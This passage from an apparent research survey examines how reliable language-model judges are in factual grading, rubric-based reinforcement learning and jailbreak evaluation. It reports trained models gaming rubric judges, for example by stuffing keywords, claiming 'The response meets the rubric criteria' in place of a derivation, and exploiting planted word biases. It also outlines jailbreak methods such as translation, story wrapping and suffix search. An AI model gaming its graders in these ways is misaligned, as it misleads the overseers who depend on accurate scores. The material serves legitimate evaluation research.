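Looking for the reference in a reply is a crude check. It can miss a correct answer in different words, such as "Holland" for "the Netherlands" (an invented example). It can also count a wrong answer that mentions the right name. The model trained on mixed rewards gave 15 replies that contained the reference, and the judge rejected 10 of them, some perhaps for this reason. Neither problem is likely to explain 40 phantoms. The suspect model's replies were unusually long, which should have made them more likely to contain the reference by accident. The phantom rate is still an estimate, and a person could have confirmed it by reading those 40 replies.

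### Did the layout fool the judge?

The suspect model's replies had a distinctive layout, with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context:". On HotpotQA, 59 percent of them had headings, compared with at most 22 percent in any other run. Su concluded that the judge had favored the replies because of this layout.

To test this, the team had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing replies without changing the answers, then graded them again. They repeated the test with a second model, which Su labels GPT-5, doing the rewriting. The table shows the share of replies the judge marked correct.

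| Model and questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed rewards, SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed rewards, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

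Rewriting raised the normal models' scores by 7 to 17 points. It lowered the suspect model's score in three of four tests, and Su's explanation is that the model's layout was already close to ideal for this judge. The fourth test doesn't fit that explanation, because GPT-4o's rewriting raised the suspect model's SimpleQA score by 10 points, almost as much as it raised the other models' scores.

Another weakness of the test is that both rewriters may have known some of the answers and corrected replies while tidying them, even though the team asked them not to. Su doesn't report how many rewritten replies contained the reference, which would have exposed such corrections. Su also describes the "Key context:" sections as fabricated, so they changed more than the layout. The judge may have responded to the invented background, the length or the confident tone as well as to the headings.

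After this run, the team replaced the judge's prompt. The original was OpenAI's grading prompt for SimpleQA, a long text with worked examples and rules about typos, hedged answers and rounded numbers. The new one has five lines and requires a one-word verdict on whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. Su reports training many more models since then without seeing reward hacking again.

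That is encouraging but weak evidence for the shorter prompt, because only one run in 16 had gone wrong with the old prompt. At the same risk, another 16 runs would all have looked normal about 36 percent of the time. Grading the suspect model's replies again with the new prompt would have been a more direct test, but Su reports no such result.

### When the reference answer is missing or wrong

In both training accidents, the judge was given the correct answer and still passed bad replies. A judge without a reference answer must also determine the correct answer itself.

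Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much this matters. They collected 1,200 replies from six models to questions on maths, reasoning and finance, and had people with finance degrees grade them. Five of the six models then acted as judges, with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with one written or corrected by a person. The researchers also recorded whether each judge had itself answered the question correctly. The table shows the agreement (kappa) between the human graders and each of two judges grading one reply at a time.

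| Judge | Reference | Questions the judge got right | Questions the judge got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | Human | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Its own | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Without a human reference, both judges did much worse on questions they had got wrong. An overall figure can hide this if the judge knows most of the answers, and the hidden errors will be on the hardest questions. A human reference removed most of the gap. With one, even Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.63 overall, ahead of GPT-4o with its own references at 0.52. But when the judges chose between two replies, GPT-4o with its own references was ahead, at 0.64 to 0.56.

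These results show a limit of the remedy that Zheng and colleagues found for the bookshop problem, in which GPT-4 first solved the question and then used its solution as the reference. The remedy works only if that solution is right. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One gave an area of 0 for the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which has an area of 3.

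Giving a judge a wrong reference can make it agree with human graders less than giving it none. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately incorrect one. It was 0.69 with a human reference and 0.61 with a GPT-4o reference that people had checked, a difference that could be due to chance. So people may not need to write the references, as long as they verify them. The human graders in this study also saw the human references, which probably increased their agreement with a judge given the same references.

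Judges also tend to be lenient when they lack a reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on replies to 5,000 prompts and found that their scores bunched near the top of the scale. The researchers think this happened because most replies seem good when a judge sees them alone. Kranti and Vajjala studied the problem in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (2026). They first tested what the judges knew about a task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared.

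Language models were also lenient when judging programming feedback. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models check one another's feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most accepted nearly all the feedback, right or wrong, and a high rating as a chatbot didn't predict better checking.

A reference helps with only some tasks. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge a reference raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, from 0.645 to 0.919 on 500 pairs. Part of that gain was automatic, because a correct answer there repeated the reference. When the same researchers tested summaries, which can be good in many ways, the judge reported more errors in correct sentences with a reference than without one, although the increase was small enough to be chance. They concluded that a reference helps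 if it is the only acceptable answer and harms if it is one of many.

Long answers to legal questions fall between these extremes, since two good answers can use different words for the same analysis. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, gives its three judges a reference solution for each case and adds three control answers of known quality: the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case. If a judge gives the last one a high score, it is rewarding the exam's own words.

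## Models trained to satisfy a grading checklist

Many questions in medicine and science have no single right answer to grade against, so developers often write a rubric for each question and use the judge's marks on its criteria as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the judge or the rubric gives credit for mentioning a point without explaining it, training will produce more answers that mention points without explaining them.

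### Turning a rubric into a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this formula for the reward:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) / (total of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

A positive criterion describes something a good answer should have, and a negative one describes a fault. Suppose a rubric for the question about autumn leaves has three positive criteria that check whether a point is mentioned, weighted 3 each, and one negative criterion for self-contradiction, weighted −1. The absolute values of the weights add up to 10. The table compares two invented answers. One is a list that mentions all three points but calls chlorophyll green in one line and yellow in the next. The other is coherent but leaves out the shorter days.

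| Criterion | Contradictory list | Coherent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions chlorophyll | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions carotenoids | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions shorter days | 3 | 0 |
| Avoids contradicting itself | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 9/10 = 0.9 | 7/10 = 0.7 |

The judge correctly marks the contradiction and withholds the point, but the list still scores higher because one extra mention is worth three times as much as consistency. The coherent answer would score higher only if the penalty were larger than 3. Some projects subtract the negative weights and divide by the positive ones alone, which still puts the list ahead, at 0.89 to 0.67.

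The ranking of the two answers matters more than their scores. In the usual training method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If these two answers were the whole group, the average would be 0.8. Training would then push the model towards the list and away from the coherent answer, even though the coherent answer had earned most of the available points.

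### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much of a model's progress on a rubric is real. They trained Qwen2.5 7B separately on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. For each subject, they did one training run with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, keeping all other settings the same.

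Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed the reference panel. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science, and most of its errors were lenient.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the model answer 300 test questions. They identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, and counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong, measured by weight, rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

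These percentages count only new credits, so they don't mean that 65 percent of the model's total reward was false. Part of the rise could come from slower learning. A judge's verdicts vary slightly between checks, so some new credits are given by chance, and these make up a larger share as real gains become rarer.

By other measures, too, the model stopped improving while its reward kept rising. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the model's answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The model was still better than before training, but it gained nothing in the second half of the run. HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 assigned using physicians' rubrics, rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200 and then fell to 0.28. In the run with the strong judge, they reached 0.32. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same increase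 in wrong credits, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

### What the judges wrongly credited

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge made the error, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the judge did | Share | Criterion | Answer it might credit |
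|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted one part of a criterion with several parts | 32.9% | Names the green and the yellow pigment | "Chlorophyll is green." |
| Accepted the right topic without the required claim | 21.1% | States that chlorophyll breaks down in autumn | "Chlorophyll is important in autumn." |
| Inferred a claim that the answer didn't make | 17.9% | States that the yellow pigment was there all summer | "The yellow shows through." |
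| Accepted a claim without the required support | 16.6% | Explains why the tree stops making chlorophyll | "The tree stops making chlorophyll." |
| Accepted a related but different concept | 8.3% | Names carotenoids | "Anthocyanins turn yellow." |
| Accepted too few items | 3.1% | Gives three causes | An answer with two causes |

Giving credit for topic alone is the error closest to rewarding a keyword-heavy answer. Crediting inferred claims resembles GPT-4's errors on the medical exam, where it seemed to fill in a diagnosis that the student hadn't given. Together, these two types of error account for 39 percent of the wrongly given credits.

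The strong judge wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times as the weak one, but the types of mistake appeared in nearly the same proportions for both. These proportions hardly changed during training.

The prompt had already warned against the most common type of error by instructing every judge to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied all of its parts.

### How well the panel matches people

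All these results depend on the panel, which is itself made of language models. To check the panel's grading, Mahmoud and colleagues used a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, with about 3,200 verdicts on single criteria in each subject. They measured how well the panel agreed with the experts using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
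|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

According to the researchers, the panel agreed with the experts about as well as experts agree with each other on similar tasks. But it did no better than the strong training judge, and the weak judge was only about three to seven points behind the panel members. The two judges were much further apart than that in their agreement with the panel.

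The experts also graded answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the models in the experiment. The check therefore covers ordinary answers, while the wrong credits came from answers by models trained to score well with a judge. The panel might be worse at grading those. Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes it less likely that one model's error counts as a wrong credit, but it can't remove errors that all three share. The researchers acknowledge that such shared errors are possible and call the panel a stronger reference rather than the truth.

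### Better rubric scores, worse answers

A model can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly, as with the contradictory list. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original model on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

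The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's, at about 5,800 characters versus 2,100. The grading prompt listed conciseness among the qualities and included an instruction to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A different prompt might have produced a smaller preference for the original model, and no human graders compared the two. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the prompt's emphasis on conciseness, though longer answers give judges more chances to find an error.

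The likely cause is how the rubrics assigned points. Presence criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that required the answer to avoid something, such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions," carried 8.6 percent. Because all the weights were positive, an answer with a fault missed the points for avoiding it but had none deducted.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for the other group of criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gains came from the easiest additions. The share met rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, and from 35.0 to 58.4 percent for criteria that required only a mention of a topic.

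However, a presence criterion can require more than a keyword. Criteria that required only a mention of a topic held 3.3 percent of the weight, while 49.4 percent went to criteria that required specific claims, such as how a pregnant woman's blood volume changes. A judge that applies these specific criteria strictly will reject a bare keyword. The share of them that the model met rose more slowly, from 21.1 to 33.7 percent.

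Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the factual claims in the answers. When the model's answer to a given question met more presence criteria, it tended to contain more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion that were false was about the same. The answers seem to have gained errors mainly by growing longer. This is a correlation, and the researchers don't claim that the presence criteria caused the drop in quality. They also didn't have the judges score coherence, so the study shows that training produced long answers with more mistakes but doesn't show whether the answers were incoherent.

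### A planted preference for certain words

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it's hard to trace a model's behaviour to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a bias themselves. Their system, CHERRL, splits the reward into two parts:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

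One judge grades the answer against the rubric, which gives a clean score from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only for the planted feature and gives a bonus of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the feature therefore earns 0.9, the same as an excellent answer without it. The system records the two parts separately, so researchers can see when the model starts to optimize for the bonus.

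Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with four planted preferences, one at a time, on questions from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions. One preference was for a specific word or phrase, "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench. The other three were for blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout.

They defined the start of exploitation as the step at which the average reward had risen clearly above the clean score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

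| Planted preference | Questions | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| "Feel free" | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| "Empower" | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio helps explain why the model exploited some features sooner than others. It compares the odds of seeing a feature in good answers with its odds in bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. On both sets of questions, exploitation began later for features with lower ratios.

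Wang and colleagues suggest that when training rewards good answers, it also spreads the features found in them. If a feature appears mostly in bad answers, training for quality works against it, and the model takes longer to discover the bonus. This pattern rests on only six runs, and the size of the bonus also matters. For the phrase "feel free", the model began exploiting the bonus at step 133 when it was worth 0.3 and at step 70 when it was worth 1.0.

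In two other runs, one with a bonus for blessing phrases on VerInstruct and one with a bonus for a fixed layout on HealthBench, the model never exploited the bonus. The researchers think these features were too rare in answers to such questions. Training can only reinforce what the model happens to write, so a judge's bias may do no harm for a long time and then suddenly start to.

Training with the bonus left the models worse at their tasks than training without it. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 27.3 after training with the bonus for "empower". On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias but only to 44.4 with the bonus for "feel free", a gain of 1.6 points instead of 4.6. Rewarding self-praise did the most harm, lowering the HealthBench score to 36.1.

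CHERRL shows what happens when a model is trained against a judge that prefers certain words. It doesn't show how strong such preferences are in ordinary judges, and in the search experiments their strength varied by model. The clean score also came from a model, Qwen3.5-27B. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 randomly chosen training steps using the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That is small compared with the 0.5 bonus, but the check doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate before and after exploitation began.

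### Answers that claim to be correct

Self-praise can also raise a model's score when nobody has deliberately set up a reward for it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to say that it had answered the question instead of answering it. The researchers first trained the model to imitate answers written by a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on RubricHub's science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

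One question asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each possible state of a physical system. After 600 training steps, the model replied that it had presented the partition function and derived the distribution, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that each section was clearly labeled. It added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this reply full marks. A model trained by another method wrote out formulas and received 0.648.

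This reply names the technical terms a derivation would need but contains none of the derivation. Each of its sentences makes sense, unlike those in the keyword-heavy answer about leaves. But its claims are false, and a grader can only discover this by looking for the content they describe. The confident background sections that GPT-4o accepted in Su's failed run worked in a similar way.

To measure the effect, the researchers searched 4,096 answers for phrases that claimed correctness or mentioned the rubric, and found them in 75 percent. Qwen3-32B then graded those answers again, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The average score for the whole set fell from 0.83 to 0.42. It fell to 0.40 after a program removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer.

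The same model gave both sets of grades, so it could identify the empty answers once its instructions described what to look for. The original prompt required only a true or false verdict on each criterion, without explanations. The new prompt added both a warning and a requirement for evidence, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

The regrading also can't show how often the new prompt rejects good answers. For comparison, the researchers used answers from the other training method, whose average score barely moved, from 0.894 to 0.889. But the search had flagged only 1.7 percent of those answers, and the judge regraded only flagged ones. No people graded either set. People are also susceptible to this kind of pressure, since graders working under time limits accepted more wrong answers from models trained on human approval.

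A second run removed the instruction that seemed to have caused the first trick, and asked the larger model to write complete answers and not to maximise its score. The model still learned a trick, this time writing instructions for an answer. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote that the answer should discuss performance and provide an example of wear levelling, the technique that spreads writes evenly across a drive. The judge gave it 30 out of 30. By step 896, about 43 percent of answers contained at least five bullet points of this kind, and regrading cut the average score from 0.68 to 0.36.

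### Can a rubric penalise keywords?

Defenders of rubrics can reply that a rubric doesn't have to reward keywords and can penalise their repetition. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rubric with a heavy penalty. On a question about reinforcement learning, an answer earns 6 points for explaining the agent, the environment and the reward, but loses 7 for confusing the roles of environment and reward. An answer that gets credit for all three terms but confuses those two roles scores a net −1 on these criteria.

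Arithmetically, this reply works if the penalty is large enough. If self-contradiction had a weight of −7 instead of −1, the contradictory list about leaves would score 9/16 (0.56) and the coherent answer 13/16 (0.81). The rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used were far from this balance of positive and negative weights.

A penalty only for repetition would catch less. It might well have caught the trick in the CHERRL run with "empower", where the model stuffed the word into its answers. Several automated auditors that read the training logs identified that trick as keyword stuffing or repetition. But "feel free" appeared as a friendly closing line, which can earn the bonus without being repeated. The contradictory list can also earn its points by mentioning each term once. Most of the wrong credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' study came from missing claims or missing parts of claims, which a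 repetition penalty would not catch.

The judge that Wang, Shi and colleagues used for their final comparisons has a better rule. Its prompt defines keyword stuffing as repeating a criterion's words without the explanation, calculation or conclusion that the criterion requires, which directs the judge to check for missing content rather than how often a word occurs. The large drop in scores after regrading suggests that such rules can work on finished answers. But the researchers didn't use the stricter prompts as the reward during training, so their results don't show whether a model would learn to get around them.

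### Repairs to the rubric

Some repairs change how criteria are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. It proposes grouping criteria so that an answer earns the points only if it meets all of them. If each mention in the leaf rubric counted only in an answer without contradictions, the contradictory list would score 0 and the coherent answer 6/9, or 0.67. However, one small slip could also reduce a good answer's score to 0, and the list would get full marks if the judge overlooked the contradiction.

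*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but scores answers on a random selection of its criteria each time, so that the model can't rely on any particular one. This avoids having to write penalties for known tricks. It seems less suited to stopping keyword lists, because a list that earns credit on every presence criterion will also earn it on any selection.

Other repairs add criteria. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model to look for tricks during training. The model reads groups of scored answers, finds flaws that the higher-scoring answers share, such as padding or formulaic openings, and writes a negative criterion for each flaw. This could deal with a trick that nobody had predicted, but only after it had started to earn rewards.

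*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to exploit a rubric before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer has a serious flaw, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses credit. In one example, the rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

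After up to seven rounds of this, the rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score in 77.1 percent of cases, compared with 70.1 percent for the first drafts. Accuracy reached only 71.7 percent when the attacking model described possible flaws without writing out the bad answers. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria. But the method depends on models to confirm the flaws, and the researchers warn that a mistake at that stage can end up in the rubric.

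A team can also limit the damage by stopping training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without it. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The method needs no outside judge, but it can't reveal faults in the rubric.

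Models given all the evidence can still write rubrics that reward false claims. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a grading rubric for a question, using a set of documents that didn't support a definite answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection, but Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%". An answer giving this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying that no probability could be calculated scored 36.

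Across 150 such tasks, rubrics from eleven models scored a dishonest answer at least as highly as an honest one in 8 to 26 percent of cases. Adding safety guidance to the prompt didn't solve the problem. On 45 of the hardest tasks, the best model's rubrics failed 36 percent of the time, while rubrics based on the researchers' own lists of permitted and forbidden claims never failed, partly because the same lists determined which answers counted as dishonest.

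The measured failure rate also depended heavily on the model that checked for dishonesty. Qin and colleagues tried three configurations of the checker on the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores, and got failure rates of 33, 67 and 76 percent.

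## Jailbreak tests scored by judges and by people

Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Safety researchers test that training with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer anyway. One study can produce thousands of replies, so researchers usually use a language-model judge to identify which attacks worked. In these tests, a reply passes when the judge labels it a harmful answer. A false pass therefore makes the attack look stronger, and the model less safe, than they are.

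### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one reply passes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that this rate depends on the number of tries. If each try has an independent probability p of passing, the probability that at least one of K tries passes is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This probability is about 60 percent when p is 1 percent and K is 90.

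The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly passes one reply in 1,000. With one try per request, the reported success rate would be 0.1 percent. With 10,000 tries, which some attacks use, the judge would wrongly pass about ten replies per request, and the reported rate would be close to 100 percent.

Attacks also change the responses the judge grades. Some translate the request into a language the model handles poorly, some wrap it in a story, and some add odd strings of characters. The model may respond with garbled text, continue the story without helping, or repeat the request.

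### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Many early studies counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can be misleading. An earlier team had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43 percent of the time against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the replies were generally vacuous or incoherent.

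They built a judge, StrongREJECT, that also grades usefulness. It decides whether a reply refuses, rates how specific and how convincing the reply is from 1 to 5, and converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply with the lowest rating on both qualities. A willing reply rated 3 for specificity and 4 for how convincing it is scores (0.5 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.63.

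To check the scores, five people rated 1,361 replies that four models gave to 17 kinds of attack. The table compares the human ratings with the results of several automatic methods, including a classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The last column covers only the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Method | Average overscoring (scale of 0 to 1) | Correlation with the human ranking of attacks |
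|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric with GPT-4o mini | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The search for refusal phrases tended to rank the attacks in reverse. Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks that get past a model's refusals also make its answers worse. To separate the two effects, they applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests anyway. They also tested GPT-4o on harmless exam questions with the attacks applied. In both experiments, the attacks that best prevented refusals tended to lower answer quality the most, so a judge that checks only whether the model was willing to answer will overrate them.

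Nguyen and colleagues repeated the translation attack on three small open models, using 50 requests and four languages. A search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0 percent, a classifier trained on human preferences gave 62.7 percent, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric gave 2.7 percent. The researchers then read the 50 replies from one of the models, Vicuna, that the classifier had scored. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter falsely accusing someone to their employer, it returned a reworded version of the request.

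These replies contain the request's words but no answer, much like the nonsense passages with an inserted search query. The classifier passed 40 of Vicuna's 50 replies, so it must have passed at least 21 of the 31 that only repeated the request.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, with no attack. Every request received at least one reply without a refusal phrase, so the success rate by that measure was 100 percent. The rate was 50 percent when Qwen3-30B judged the replies, and about 42 percent when one of the researchers read them informally. Some replies were incoherent but contained words from the request.

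### Four safety judges and 6,642 human labels

Most jailbreak studies now use a language model as the judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested four specialised judges (models fine-tuned to recognise harmful text): Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and attacked four open models, ranging from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Qwen3 with 32 billion. They used five methods:

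- asking directly, many times
- searching for text to add to the request
- running a similar search guided by a judge's scores
- making small random changes to the request, over as many as 10,000 tries
- having another model keep rewording the request

A fifth judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, screened the replies, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. The scale ran from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and scores of 3 or above counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people to label 4,272 more. When they reviewed 90 labels, they agreed with 95 percent of the judgements about whether a reply was harmful.

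The paper contains several inconsistent figures. It gives the total number of replies as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, but the two batches add up to 6,642. It describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78 percent of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22 percent, which reverses the two percentages. The paper also reports fewer replies at each higher level of harm, which supports the counts. It mentions four attacks before describing five.

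With the percentages corrected, people considered only 22 percent of the flagged replies harmful, so the screening judge's precision on this material was about 0.22.

To test the other four judges, Schwinn and colleagues selected 2,746 of the labelled replies, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57 percent according to the paper's text and 53 percent according to a figure caption. On replies to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for the larger Gemma model. Each combination of attack and model had only about 137 replies, so each of these results is uncertain by roughly 8 points either way.

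Changing the score at which a reply counts as harmful would not have fixed this. The researchers measured how often JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would do this half the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge did it 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack.

### Correcting the reported rate

Schwinn and colleagues propose multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. Suppose an attack produces one flagged reply for each of 80 requests out of 100, and the judge's precision is 0.25. Only about 20 of those replies are harmful, so the success rate falls from 80 percent to about 20 percent. In one of their comparisons, the attack that used random changes and thousands of tries had the highest reported rate and the lowest corrected rate.

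They also recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply independently has a 22 percent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 1 − 0.78^5, or about 71 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption, because replies to the same request tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, the flagged replies are all harmful for 22 percent of requests and all harmless for the rest, so collecting five replies to a request would leave the probability of getting a harmful one at 22 percent. A persistent attack can also produce five wrongly flagged replies to a request that the model never really answers. Extra flagged replies are most useful if somebody reads them.

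The two calculations also can't be combined by simple multiplication. Suppose 80 of 100 requests each have five independent flagged replies, and each flagged reply has a 0.22 chance of being harmful. About 57 requests then have at least one harmful answer, but multiplying the reported rate by 0.22 gives only about 18. The multiplication works only when each flagged request has one flagged reply.

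Precision also does not measure how many harmful replies a judge misses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. The table gives the results for two judges. The last three columns are calculated from Gao's figures and count individual replies, not requests.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Reported rate | Rate × precision | Human rate |
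|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% | 8% | 45% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which finds nearly all the harmful replies. It does almost nothing for Qwen2.5, which is usually right when it flags a reply but misses five in six harmful ones. A fuller correction also uses sensitivity and specificity. Gao didn't tune the prompt for Qwen2.5, so a better prompt might have found more of the harmful replies.

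### Hard cases selected by another judge

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges in adversarial tests do little better than chance. Their evidence supports this only for replies that another judge has already flagged, a much narrower group than all the replies in a jailbreak test.

Most replies to attacks are refusals, which are easy to grade. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are refusals and a screening judge flags the other 100. A second judge that recognises every refusal but guesses on the flagged replies, getting half of them right, would be correct on 950 replies, or 95 percent. A study that labelled only the flagged replies would report that judge's accuracy as 50 percent.

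The screening was practical, since labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. But it also removed every harmful reply that the screening judge had missed, so the study can't show how many there were. It may also have collected mistakes that the other judges were likely to share.

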